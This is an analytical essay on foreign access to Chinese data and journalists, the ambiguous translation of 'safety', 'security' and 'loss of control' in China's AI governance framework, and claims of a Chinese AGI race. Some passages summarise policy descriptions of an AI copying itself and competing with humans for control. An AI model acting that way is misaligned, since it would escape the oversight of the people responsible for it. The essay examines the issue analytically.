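Beijing limited foreigners' access to Chinese data well before it limited AI researchers' travel. Between September 2022 and the spring of 2023, four Chinese data services closed some or all of their records to users abroad. They were CNKI, the country's main academic database; Wind, which sells financial and economic data; and the company-registry services Qichacha and Tianyancha. CNKI holds more than 90 percent of the scholarly work published in China, according to an estimate in Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023).

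| Service | When | What users abroad lost | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNKI | 1 April 2023 | Theses, conference papers, patents, the census and statistical yearbooks | The main collection of journal articles |
| Wind | From September 2022 | Some home and land sales, and later the shareholders and controllers of companies | Most other data |
| Qichacha | By spring 2023 | Company records | Access with a Chinese phone number |
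| Tianyancha | By spring 2023 | Company records | Access from an internet address in mainland China |

The cuts varied between subscribers. Readers at one Hong Kong university would keep access to theses, according to HKBU Library's *Access to certain CNKI databases suspended from 1 April 2023* (2023), while California Digital Library's *Select CNKI resources undergo temporary suspension* (2023) listed theses among the losses. More than ten foreign clients of Wind said they had lost access only to the company registry, according to Bloomberg's *China restricts overseas access to corporate registry databases* (2023), though the Wall Street Journal reported that some think tanks could not renew their subscriptions. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) therefore overstated the cuts in its opening claim that China was blocking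 "anybody outside its borders" from major databases. The rest of the article describes researchers getting around the limits.

Foreign users regained most of their access to CNKI after about a year, rather than the three to six months that the Hong Kong library expected. The University of California could use CNKI's theses, census data and yearbooks again by April 2024, according to California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024). East View's *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023), which CNKI's foreign distributor keeps up to date, still showed patents and the citation database as suspended then. Losing the patents matters little because free sites such as Google Patents also carry Chinese filings.

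Access to company records has been slower to return. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) notes that in November 2025 Aiqicha, a registry service run by Baidu, still told visitors that it did not support access from outside mainland China.

Brussee also tried to load all 13,508 official Chinese government websites from Shanghai and from 13 places outside the mainland. From Shanghai, 91.3 percent of them opened, compared with about two-thirds from Hong Kong and Taiwan and fewer than half from everywhere else. But only about a tenth of the sites were deliberately blocking foreigners, so a report that China blocks half of its government websites would exaggerate about fivefold. Some of the blocking sites refused requests based on the visitor's internet address, while others let only computers inside China look up the site's name. Most of the other failed requests timed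 out. Brussee traced one that bounced between machines inside China until it expired, which points to bad connections.

Brussee found no sign of a single national policy behind the blocks. Local officials lose marks in their annual reviews if a website leaks something sensitive, but not if foreigners can't open it. Departments in Inner Mongolia, where DeepSeek is reportedly building its data centre, are among those that block domain name look-ups. An analyst who can't open a planning notice there may well have hit a deliberate block, but the block probably has nothing to do with DeepSeek.

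### Did American think tanks cause the closures?

On 7 May 2023 Lingling Wei of the Wall Street Journal reported that studies by American think tanks had alarmed senior Chinese officials. The studies used open Chinese sources to examine subjects such as cooperation between the army and private companies. Wei's article named CSET and CNAS, the think tank that published the survey of smuggled-chip listings. *China clamps down on access to public data* (McFall, 2023) highlights CSET's *Silicon Twist* of June 2022, which used public purchase records to find out which AI chips the Chinese army was buying.

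This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one newspaper's unnamed sources, and a later account states it with more certainty. According to Bloomberg's *China limits data after US research spurred alarm, WSJ says*, the Journal reported that the studies were "at least in part" the reason. CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) cites the Journal but drops that qualification, saying that Beijing acted in response to the reports. Think tanks have some reason to favor an account in which their work alarms China's leaders. CSET's own statement, in *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid*, confirms only that it learned of changes to its CNKI access in March.

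The dates suggest another cause. In July 2022, China's internet regulator issued rules requiring security reviews before companies send certain data abroad. The rules took effect that September. That month, a Wind salesperson told a client that the regulator had ordered the company to withhold some data, according to *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (Zhu and Xie, 2023). CNKI gave the same rules as its reason. *Silicon Twist* came out only a month before the rules were issued, so it is very unlikely to have prompted them.

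The think-tank studies may still have influenced which records the regulator chose to restrict. In March 2023 it told data providers to restrict company registrations, patents, procurement documents, journals and yearbooks, according to the American Foreign Policy Council's summary of the Journal's reporting. These are nearly the same records the studies had used. The list comes from the same newspaper, though, so it isn't independent support. Brussee found a 2018 article on the website of China's state secrets agency that expressed concern about foreigners mining open data. Chinese officials had therefore feared this for years before the new rules gave them a way to act on it.

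### Raids and the law

The databases closed during a wider crackdown on people who gather information for foreigners. In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. The foreign ministry said the firm was suspected of unlawful business operations. Mintz said in March 2025 that all five were free. In April 2023 officials questioned staff at the Shanghai office of the consultancy Bain, and in May the Financial Times reported a police visit to Capvision, which puts investors in touch with industry experts. None of the three cases is known to have concerned AI, but these firms could ask people for information that isn't in a registry.

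That April China also widened its anti-espionage law to cover all documents and data related to national security, without defining that term. Victor Shih, a political scientist in San Diego, told The China Project that even using publicly available information could now violate the law. The danger falls mainly on people inside China, such as a research assistant in Beijing who sends an army purchase notice to an analyst in Washington.

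By 2026 companies also had to think about what their engineers said. In an August note, the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) asked whether "oral communications" could count as sending controlled technology abroad. It also advised companies to treat overseas trips by core technical staff differently from routine travel. The note did not report a ban, and law firms have a commercial interest in pointing out risks. But engineers whose employers follow this sort of advice are likely to say less to foreigners, even about things that no rule covers. They may also have fewer chances to talk, because some now need official approval to travel.

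### Foreign correspondents

In 2020 China expelled more than a dozen American reporters from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, after the US government limited how many staff Chinese state media could keep in the United States. Wei was one of them, so she reported the story about the databases from outside China.

China next expelled a journalist from an American outlet in February 2026. It ordered out Vivian Wang, one of the New York Times' two remaining correspondents in the country, after the newspaper invited Taiwan's president to a conference (Roush, *China expelled NYTimes journalist after Taiwan president spoke at DealBook summit*, 2026). The United States then revoked the visa of a journalist from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (Associated Press, *US and China trade journalist expulsions days after Trump visits Xi*, 2026). Semafor's *Expulsion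 of NYT reporter shows China's dual-track visa strategy* (2026) observes that news organisations now produce most of the serious coverage of China from outside the country.

The reporters who remain find it hard to get people to talk. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of China surveyed 89 correspondents in February and March 2026 for its *Media Freedoms Report 2025* (2026). Seventy-seven percent said sources had turned down interviews because they weren't allowed to speak to foreign media, and 64 percent said police or other officials had obstructed them. Almost a third knew of sources who had faced questioning or other trouble afterwards. Nearly half said new subjects, including emerging technologies, had become sensitive in the past year.

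The survey covers all kinds of reporting, and correspondents with bad experiences may be more likely to answer it. Some sources may also have used the rules as a polite way to refuse. Still, the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China's *Media Freedoms Report 2024* (2025) had already found that half of correspondents said more subjects were off-limits than the year before, so the list has grown two years in a row.

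Much English-language news about Chinese labs relies on "people familiar with the matter", partly because sources who could lose their jobs or be visited by the police won't agree to be named.

### What AI researchers lost

The data restrictions did little harm to research on the models themselves, because the leading labs publish their technical papers in English for free. Few people needed CNKI to learn how DeepSeek-V3 works. The restrictions did more harm to research on who uses Chinese AI and for what.

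*Silicon Twist*, a CSET report, covers the AI chips that the Chinese army buys. Researchers studying this question collect notices that mention AI chips, in which military units invite bids or announce a winner. They then look up each winning company in a registry to see who owns it and whether it makes chips or only resells them. CSET found that the army was mostly buying American designs, often through Chinese middlemen.

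CSET published another such study in September 2025, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, which drew on more than 2,800 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. But looking up company owners has become harder. A researcher abroad now needs a Chinese phone number, a connection that appears to come from the mainland, or a copy of the records from a vendor on the shopping site Taobao. Anyone who buys a copy has to trust that the vendor hasn't altered it. Readers also have trouble checking the findings, and The China Project points out that this now affects older US government reports that cite Qichacha.

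Analysts have turned to other evidence, such as satellite images, job advertisements and tests of downloaded models. These are good sources, but they provide different information. For example, analysts can learn from a test that a model writes good code, but not whether the army has bought a service built on it.

Tessa Baker of CSET warned in 2023 that losing Chinese data could lead to "exaggerated perceptions of China's technical advances", because people would rely on hearsay. CSET had an interest in getting its access back, but the warning was reasonable. Missing data can also lead sceptics to dismiss Chinese achievements because they can't find a record of them. The closures don't explain every bad estimate. Alexandr Wang's claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s was hearsay, but none of the closed databases would have listed a private company's chips.

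### Meeting the labs in Shanghai

Foreign analysts can still talk to people at the labs, especially at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), which Shanghai hosts every July. Three contributors to the Asia Society's China centre went in 2026, and *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes panels, closed-door meetings and conversations around the exhibition. A Huawei engineer explained to Triolo the design of a new system that links up to 8,192 of the company's chips.

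Practitioners at a conference meant to show off Chinese hardware told Graylin things that aren't in any filing, including that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Graylin concluded that labs still train their leading models largely on Nvidia Blackwells that they reach through partners outside China. That conclusion counts against ChinaTalk's doubt that Chinese companies can use overseas chips for large training runs. The practitioners' account is more believable because it was unflattering to the hardware on show. But the article doesn't name the speakers or their companies, so outsiders can't tell how many labs the account applies to.

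Company accounts can correct some of what is said at conferences. Graylin writes that Chinese labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, but MiniMax's half-year results, published a month later, showed its foreign share of revenue falling. Graylin also calls DeepSeek "partially state-owned", which is true only in that a national fund supplied about 2 percent of the money in its first outside funding round.

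The hardest statement to interpret was lab leaders' claim at WAIC that the government was not pressing them to close their open-weight models. Yet on 8 July, nine days before the conference opened, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) had reported that officials were discussing limits on foreign access with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Graylin suggests that the labs had not yet heard, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the government had something narrower in mind than closing models in general.

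The first suggestion can't apply to the companies that were in the meetings. The third looks best in hindsight, because in October the government proposed export controls that were narrower than a ban. Graylin doesn't list another possibility, that the leaders knew about the talks and decided not to discuss them with foreigners, as many of the correspondents' sources would have done.

### Less access, or different access?

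Outsiders know far more about what Chinese models can do than they did in 2022, when there were few strong ones to download. They also have two labs' accounts, which did not exist then. Over the same period, they have lost easy access to company records, and most of the American reporters who once worked in Beijing are no longer there. The labs opened their models and the state restricted the records for separate reasons, so outsiders could have had both kinds of access.

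Ownership records, contracts and people willing to talk have become scarcer, and analysts need these sources to judge a lab's intentions and its ties to the army or the government.

Access to models now depends on the state as well. On 16 October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which could restrict models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*), though the draft names no models. Six days later an account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad (*China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). That looks more like a permit system than a ban, and Moonshot's newest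 model was still available to download in early December.

The draft exempts access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If Beijing held back the weights of the largest models, foreigners could still send those models questions and score the answers. But they could no longer count a model's parameters or compare its weights with another company's, as HonestAGI did with Pangu. They could test the model only through the developer's service, and the developer could change it between tests.

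## One Chinese word for safety and security

Beijing publishes English versions of some of its AI policy documents, which foreigners can often read without a Chinese phone number or a translator. But these versions can mislead, often because of one word. Anquan (安全) means protection from both accidents and enemies, while English has a separate word for each, "safety" and "security". The translator's choice between them can make a document about hackers and censorship look like one about dangerous machines, or the reverse.

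English-language writers on AI mostly use "safety" for harm that comes from a system's own faults or aims, and "security" for harm that people do to the system or with it. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* compares worrying only about misuse to worrying about who is flying an airplane and ignoring whether the airplane is safe. Even in English, people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably, so Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) set out to define them in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*.

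Chinese readers can usually tell from the surrounding words whether 安全 (anquan) means safety or security. 安全带 is a seat belt, 国家安全 is national security and 网络安全 is cybersecurity. The compound 人工智能安全 (AI anquan) is less clear. *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a January 2026 report from the government research institute CAICT, contrasts it with cybersecurity and data security and calls its defences less mature. That rules out the narrowest meanings, but the term could still refer to accidents or attacks.

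Official translations can narrow the word's meaning further. In September 2025, a vocabulary lesson on China Daily's Chinese site translated 安全 as "safety" for AI and "security" for cyberspace in the same sentence. Some Chinese scholars avoid choosing between the two English words. *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines* (Wu, Wang and Shi, 2026) treats security and safety as one subject, abbreviated in English as "SS".

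Translation from English to Chinese has the same problem. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal a focus on crime and national security. Chinese translations usually use 人工智能安全研究所 for both names, so readers cannot see the change unless the translator adds a note.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

On 9 September 2024, TC260, a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) with its own English translation. Xinhua, the state news agency, used "security" instead of "safety" in its report on the same document, *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). Version 2.0 of the framework followed on 15 September 2025.

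The table compares the official English with the wording in two China Daily articles, one from 2024 and Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025). China Daily's versions are separate from TC260's, but it is a state newspaper, so they are not independent of the government. The Chinese from version 2.0 comes from *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual glossary by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS).

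| Chinese | Official English | China Daily |
|---|---|---|
| 安全、可靠、公平、透明 (1.0) | "safe, reliable, equitable, and transparent" | "secure, reliable, fair and transparent" |
| 严防……失控风险 (2.0) | "strictly prevent any uncontrolled risks" | "guard against runaway risks" |
| 现有管控体系失效 (2.0) | "render existing control systems ineffective" | "undermining existing control regimes" |
| 不排除…… (2.0) | "AI may undergo sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" | "it cannot be excluded that AI may experience" such leaps |

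The Chinese adjective can mean either "safe", which in English suggests that an AI won't harm the people who use it, or "secure", which suggests that it is protected against intruders.

The official English weakens the line on 失控风险, literally "risks of loss of control", because an "uncontrolled risk" could be any danger that nobody is managing, such as a data leak. The Chinese sentence is about losing control in a way that threatens humanity's survival. Jiang's translation in a summary of a professor's commentary, "runaway risks", is closer. Someone who read only the official translation could underestimate how directly the drafters addressed loss of control.

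The phrase about "control systems" could mislead in the other direction. The Chinese passage is about terrorists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the failure of systems that limit the spread of such weapons. Because the document is about AI, readers might think the phrase refers to the mechanisms that keep a model in check.

The passage about leaps in intelligence also describes an AI that copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. The Chinese phrase 不排除 means "not ruling out", so "may" is a fair translation, but a headline saying that China expects AI to become self-aware would misrepresent the passage.

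"Security" is the right translation in other parts of version 1.0. Its opening principle calls for "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", a phrase also used in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The Chinese text of the Initiative has 安全观, a "security concept", and Xi Jinping used the same formula in 2014 about relations between Asian states. Translating it as "safety" would make a diplomatic slogan look like a pledge about product quality. The Initiative also mentions protecting 社会安全, or public safety and order. TC260's English text has a heading on "social security risks", which British or American readers might think is about pensions.

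The hazards TC260 lists show how broad anquan (安全) is. It puts "ideological security" under "information and content safety", a phrase that an English reader might connect with protecting children online. It also counts foreign export restrictions on chips and software among AI's "inherent safety risks". In English, American chip controls look out of place beside biased training data and unreliable answers, but anquan also covers threats to supply.

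English summaries can make it hard to see what changed between versions. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that version 1.0 already had three classes of risk, including one for indirect effects such as job losses and electricity use. The text of version 1.0, from 2024, has only two classes and doesn't mention electricity. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, correctly describes the third class as new.

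### "Controllable" and "loss of control"

Kekong (可控), "controllable", also has two meanings. In 2019 a national expert committee made 安全可控, "safe and controllable", one of eight principles in its *新一代人工智能治理原则*, where it describes how AI systems should behave. But in the common phrase 自主可控, "independent and controllable", it means not depending on foreign suppliers. A domestic chip can be 自主可控 even if nobody can predict what the model running on it will do. An official who calls for "controllable AI" may therefore want human oversight, Huawei chips or both, and someone reading only the English can't tell which.

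Shikong (失控), "loss of control", is just as broad. Chinese speakers use it for a skidding car, an epidemic, an angry crowd or online opinion that the authorities can no longer manage. According to CISS, Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of the term. The glossary proposes that it mean that the system does not run according to human aims, or that humans cannot effectively supervise it and intervene.

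The framework uses "loss of control" (失控) for quite different things. In version 1.0, the term includes failures caused by improper use of, or outside attacks on, systems such as self-driving cars. Version 2.0 has a heading on 失控 of weapons knowledge, which refers to the danger that extremists obtain it. Only the passage on self-awareness describes AI escaping human control. An analyst who counted every 失控 as evidence of concern about runaway AI would overcount.

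American and Chinese experts have tried to reduce such confusion. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

### "Always under human control"

Xi used related language with Donald Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. China's official account also said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

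The phrase had already appeared in Version 2.0 of the framework as 始终处于人类控制之下, officially translated as "always under human control". Beijing had published the demand at home a year before the summit, which counts against the idea that Xi only wanted to please an American audience.

It is still unclear what the phrase commits anyone to. The CISS glossary suggests borrowing two tests from international law that courts use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and helps organise and plan its operations. It has "effective control" only if it directly orders the particular act. People could have overall control of an AI system that makes thousands of decisions nobody sees, but not effective control of those decisions. China's phrase is compatible with either standard.

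It also does not specify which humans are in control. Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that an AI outside human control would also be outside the Communist Party's. Party leaders can fear a runaway system both for the same reason as everyone else and because it would threaten their rule.

The American accounts also introduce changes of wording. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's statement that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Judging whether this was a Chinese concession requires knowing which term Beijing uses in Chinese.

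In November the leaders met again, in Shenzhen, and still disagreed sharply, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then announced a narrower agreement on human control. "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," he told CNBC, using the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence (quoted in Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). As he described it, the agreement covers military decisions but not a civilian model that copies itself onto other computers, which is the kind of case version 2.0 describes.

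### Censorship or catastrophe

The broad meaning of anquan makes it easy to mistake censorship for concern about catastrophic risk. For example, companies must submit a 安全评估 when they register a public chatbot, which covers training data and forbidden topics. If an English article calls this a "safety assessment", readers may think it tests whether the chatbot will help with bioweapons or try to escape.

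China's binding AI rules have mostly been meant to control content. Singer and Sheehan (2025) trace their history in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*. The rules on recommendation algorithms of March 2022 required platforms to promote "positive energy", and rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023 and on generative AI later that year. They conclude that by 2022 content control had become the top priority in China's AI governance.

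In the Asia Society's account of the July 2026 AI conference in Shanghai, Graylin and colleagues report that contacts close to the regulators said "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. According to Graylin, the labs treated safety as a matter of compliance, and loss of control over AI was largely absent from their priorities. Some people at the conference argued that American chip restrictions make AI less safe because labs short of compute cut corners on testing. That is plausible, but labs that want more chips also have an incentive to say it.

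The opposite mistake is to assume that everything under 安全 is censorship. Both versions also cover the risk of humans losing control of AI, and their measures against it would not help to remove a forbidden topic from a chatbot's answers. Version 1.0 listed the risk that AI would try to seize control from humans, but only in one sentence under "ethical risks", and the only technical measure it matched to that risk was emergency controls for AI in key sectors such as government. Version 2.0 put human control at the top of a new appendix on trustworthy AI, said that people should keep the final decision, and proposed circuit breakers for extreme situations.

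Chinese experts also discuss these dangers in ways that censorship can't easily explain. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) warns of an irreversible loss of human control. Three prominent Chinese scientists and policy scholars, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, co-wrote it, and Tsinghua published a Chinese translation. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains officials, wrote about preventing an AI "Chernobyl accident" in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (翁, 2025). That paper had funding from a project on national security law, so even a Chinese author who works on "security" may be worried about accidents.

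Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, has collected many such examples in its reports on the field in China. In July 2025 it and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models, including biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control. Concordia AI wants these risks to get more attention, so it may be inclined to find signs that they do, but foreigners can read the documents themselves.

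Some officials and scholars don't separate the two kinds of concern. According to Jiang, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote in a commentary on the internet regulator's website that version 2.0 protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. A translator can't divide that list neatly between "safety" and "security".

The Asia Society's contributors disagree about how much has changed. Paul Triolo thinks Xi's remarks at the conference show that China's safety researchers should now be taken seriously, and says one leading researcher joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Graylin expected Beijing to show little interest in proposals about loss of control, and thought cooperation against criminals and terrorists was more promising. They were partly describing different people, since Triolo was writing mostly about research institutes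 and Graylin about regulators and companies. Xi asked for both human control and joint work against misuse in September, which is consistent with both views.

Chinese officials appear to take catastrophic risk seriously enough to write it into technical guidance, but to enforce rules on content much more consistently. Sheehan and Singer think the framework is aimed mainly at a domestic audience, because the regulator released it at a national cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later. The framework can also lead to rules. TC260 drafted a plan for standards four months after version 1.0, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. But labels help censors as well as users, so these standards are poor evidence of concern about runaway AI. Binding tests for loss of control would be much better evidence.

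### Checking a translated claim

An analyst can avoid most of these errors by quoting the Chinese, finding the hazards the text lists, and checking who must do what. For example, CISS's English summary of version 2.0 says developers "will be required to" test regularly for potential loss of control, which could easily become a headline about mandatory safety tests in China.

The Chinese sentence begins 开发者定期进行测试, "developers regularly conduct tests", and has no word for "required". The hazard is 技术失控风险, the risk of losing control of the technology, so the sentence isn't about political content. The framework is not binding, and the sentence mentions no regulator to receive the results and no penalty for skipping the tests. An accurate report would say that Chinese technical guidance recommends that developers test for loss of control.

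The same check gives a different answer for the 安全评估 of public chatbots. "Security assessment" is the better translation there, with a note that much of the security is the Party's. The company has to submit the assessment to the internet regulator, which has legal power to act if it doesn't, and many of the listed hazards are things a chatbot must not say.

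## The claim that Beijing is racing to AGI and directs the labs

A translated term also matters in the larger argument over whether the Chinese government is racing to build AGI. The best-known official call for the United States to join such a race is in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report to Congress. The Commission's top recommendation that November was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Under this plan, Congress would fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating.

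### The Commission's evidence

The chapter gives plenty of evidence that China wants to lead in AI. The State Council's 2017 plan called for China to be a world leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. In 2024 the premier announced AI+, an initiative to spread AI through the economy. By one estimate the state had put $197.5 billion into the chip industry since 2014, and ministries wanted to raise national computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. By the chapter's count, 119 of almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese army awarded in part of 2020 were for AI.

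None of this is specific to AGI, and the chapter's section on AI never uses the term. All of the army contracts predate ChatGPT, and more than half were for autonomous vehicles or for intelligence and surveillance. The Commission also says that the United States led in models and computing power, and that censorship might hold Chinese models back.

When the report came out, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely replied that nothing in the 793-page report supported this, because it mentioned AGI only where it urged the United States to race. Lovely also found basic mistakes in the report, which refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and defines AGI both as matching human abilities and as surpassing the sharpest minds at every task.

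Lovely is right about the missing evidence. The commission's mistakes, such as misnaming a chatbot, matter less because they don't show that it was wrong about Beijing. Lovely's own evidence about China's aims is also limited, and he did not claim to have proved that China wasn't racing. He notes that the 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, or about $190 billion in 2024 money, which is not far above ordinary market forecasts. But officials set that target five years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what they wanted in 2024.

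Two commissioners defended the recommendation in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Michael Kuiken said that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". He thought the United States should assume that China's progress would surprise it, and not wait for intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. Randall Schriver worried more about complacency than about a lack of regulation.

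The commissioners argue for a crash programme as insurance, so they don't need proof that China is racing. Their argument is reasonable if the insurance has few downsides, but an American crash programme could prompt China to start racing. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Lovely reprinted, asked what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two once Beijing had seen that AGI was possible and begun its own programme. The commissioners did not answer that question.

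DeepSeek's release of R1, two months after the report, seemed to support Kuiken's warning about surprises. But R1 was evidence of a Chinese lab's abilities and did not resolve the dispute over what the government wanted.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has since put more weight on other technologies and on the use of AI in industry. Its 2025 annual report called for a major quantum programme, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The Commission's working paper *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China could gain an advantage even without the best chips by using open models in its factories and collecting the data.

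### Mirror-imaging

Kuiken's remark that everyone is headed for AGI may be mirror-imaging, which means assuming that another actor has the aims and reasoning one would have in its place. Many people in Washington and at American labs believe that the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage. China's leaders would have good reason to race if they believed this too, but the fact that many Americans believe it isn't evidence that China's leaders do.

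The original Manhattan Project is a warning against overestimating an adversary. American leaders feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but Gwern points out that it later became obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project.

*Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, makes a similar assumption. It judges that both countries "almost certainly" see leadership in the race to AGI as critical to their national security, but the summary containing that judgement cites no Chinese official or document to support it. The company describes the 2017 plan, but that plan's stated goal was to lead in AI generally. The report also warns against repeating the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more missiles. Lovely makes the same comparison and notes that the Soviets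 had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens.

Some people also benefit from talk of a race. Graylin observes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that its loudest promoters are AI labs and investors who want light regulation and government money. Graylin spent decades helping American companies build technology businesses in China, so he may be inclined to play down the race.

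Sceptics can make the same mistake. Someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy may too easily assume that sensible Chinese planners agree.

### A term with two meanings

Many claims about Beijing's plans depend on the term 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and 通用 means "general" or "general-purpose". The term can therefore mean AGI, or just AI that handles many kinds of task, such as ChatGPT.

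In late April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the official summary of a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 most senior leaders, said 要重视通用人工智能发展. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, translates this as attaching importance to the development of "general artificial intelligence". The summary also called for attention to preventing risks. The Chinese sentence alone doesn't show whether the Politburo had endorsed AGI or general-purpose AI, so an English headline could say either.

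Officials' later statements and actions favour the more modest meaning. The state-run Economic Daily quoted the Politburo and defined 通用人工智能 as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", without saying that it had to match people. A few months later, a People's Daily article explained the term by contrasting it with specialised AI, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, which presents the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The industry ministry then included 通用人工智能 in a funding round, along with the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 chips by 2025, half as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

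Heide nevertheless sees a clear shift towards the methods of OpenAI and DeepMind. Within weeks of the Politburo meeting, the city of Beijing announced plans to pool computing power and data for developers of large models. It also wanted more research on reasoning and on making AI follow human intentions. These plans fit the modest translation too, because large language models were both the general-purpose AI of 2023 and OpenAI's intended route to AGI. The Politburo probably had such models in mind and need not have decided how far they would advance.

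The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from autumn 2025, makes the strongest case that Beijing is pursuing AGI. It translates 通用人工智能 as AGI throughout, but the meaning of the Chinese term varies across the paper's sources.

| Text | Wording | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| State Council plan, 2017 | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, one of many research topics | Unclear |
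| Name of a Beijing research institute, 2020 | 北京通用人工智能研究院 | AGI, since its task is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities |
| Politburo summary, 2023 | 要重视通用人工智能发展 | Probably general-purpose AI |
| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | 通用大模型, "general large models" | General-purpose models, since the text pairs them with models for particular industries |

Outsiders have read the 2017 plan in opposite ways. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* says that China used the plan to announce that it intended to create AGI, while the newsletter High Capacity points out that the plan uses the term AGI once, in passing.

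The Jamestown Foundation also finds AGI in texts that don't mention it. It says that a 2018 speech by Xi Jinping presupposed AGI ambitions, and that the detailed AI+ plan of August 2025 set "AGI-linked targets". If texts count as support whether or not they mention AGI, no official text could count against the claim that Beijing is racing to build it.

The argument resumed in March 2026 over China's new five-year plan, in an online discussion titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*. One participant objected that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" would be a better translation. Someone replied that five-year plans carry more weight than the 2017 document because they usually affect who gets promoted. That is a fair point, but it doesn't settle which translation is right.

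### Does the leadership want AGI first?

People often treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence: that China's leaders want to reach AGI first, that some lab founders do, and that the state directs the labs.

The institutions that the state funds are better evidence than slogans of whether China's government is racing to AGI. The city of Beijing and two national ministries backed the research institute in the table two years before ChatGPT. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring routes to AGI other than large language models. Most of the Chinese papers CSET examined from 2018 to 2022 were on routine applications, but a significant number dealt with possible precursors of AGI. Analysts who only look for huge chip clusters could therefore miss some of what the state is funding. However, a government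 can fund AGI research without making it a national priority.

Some prominent people do talk about AI in these terms. Gao Wen, a laboratory head who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the People's Daily in February 2025 that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong" and was a strategic high ground in great-power competition.

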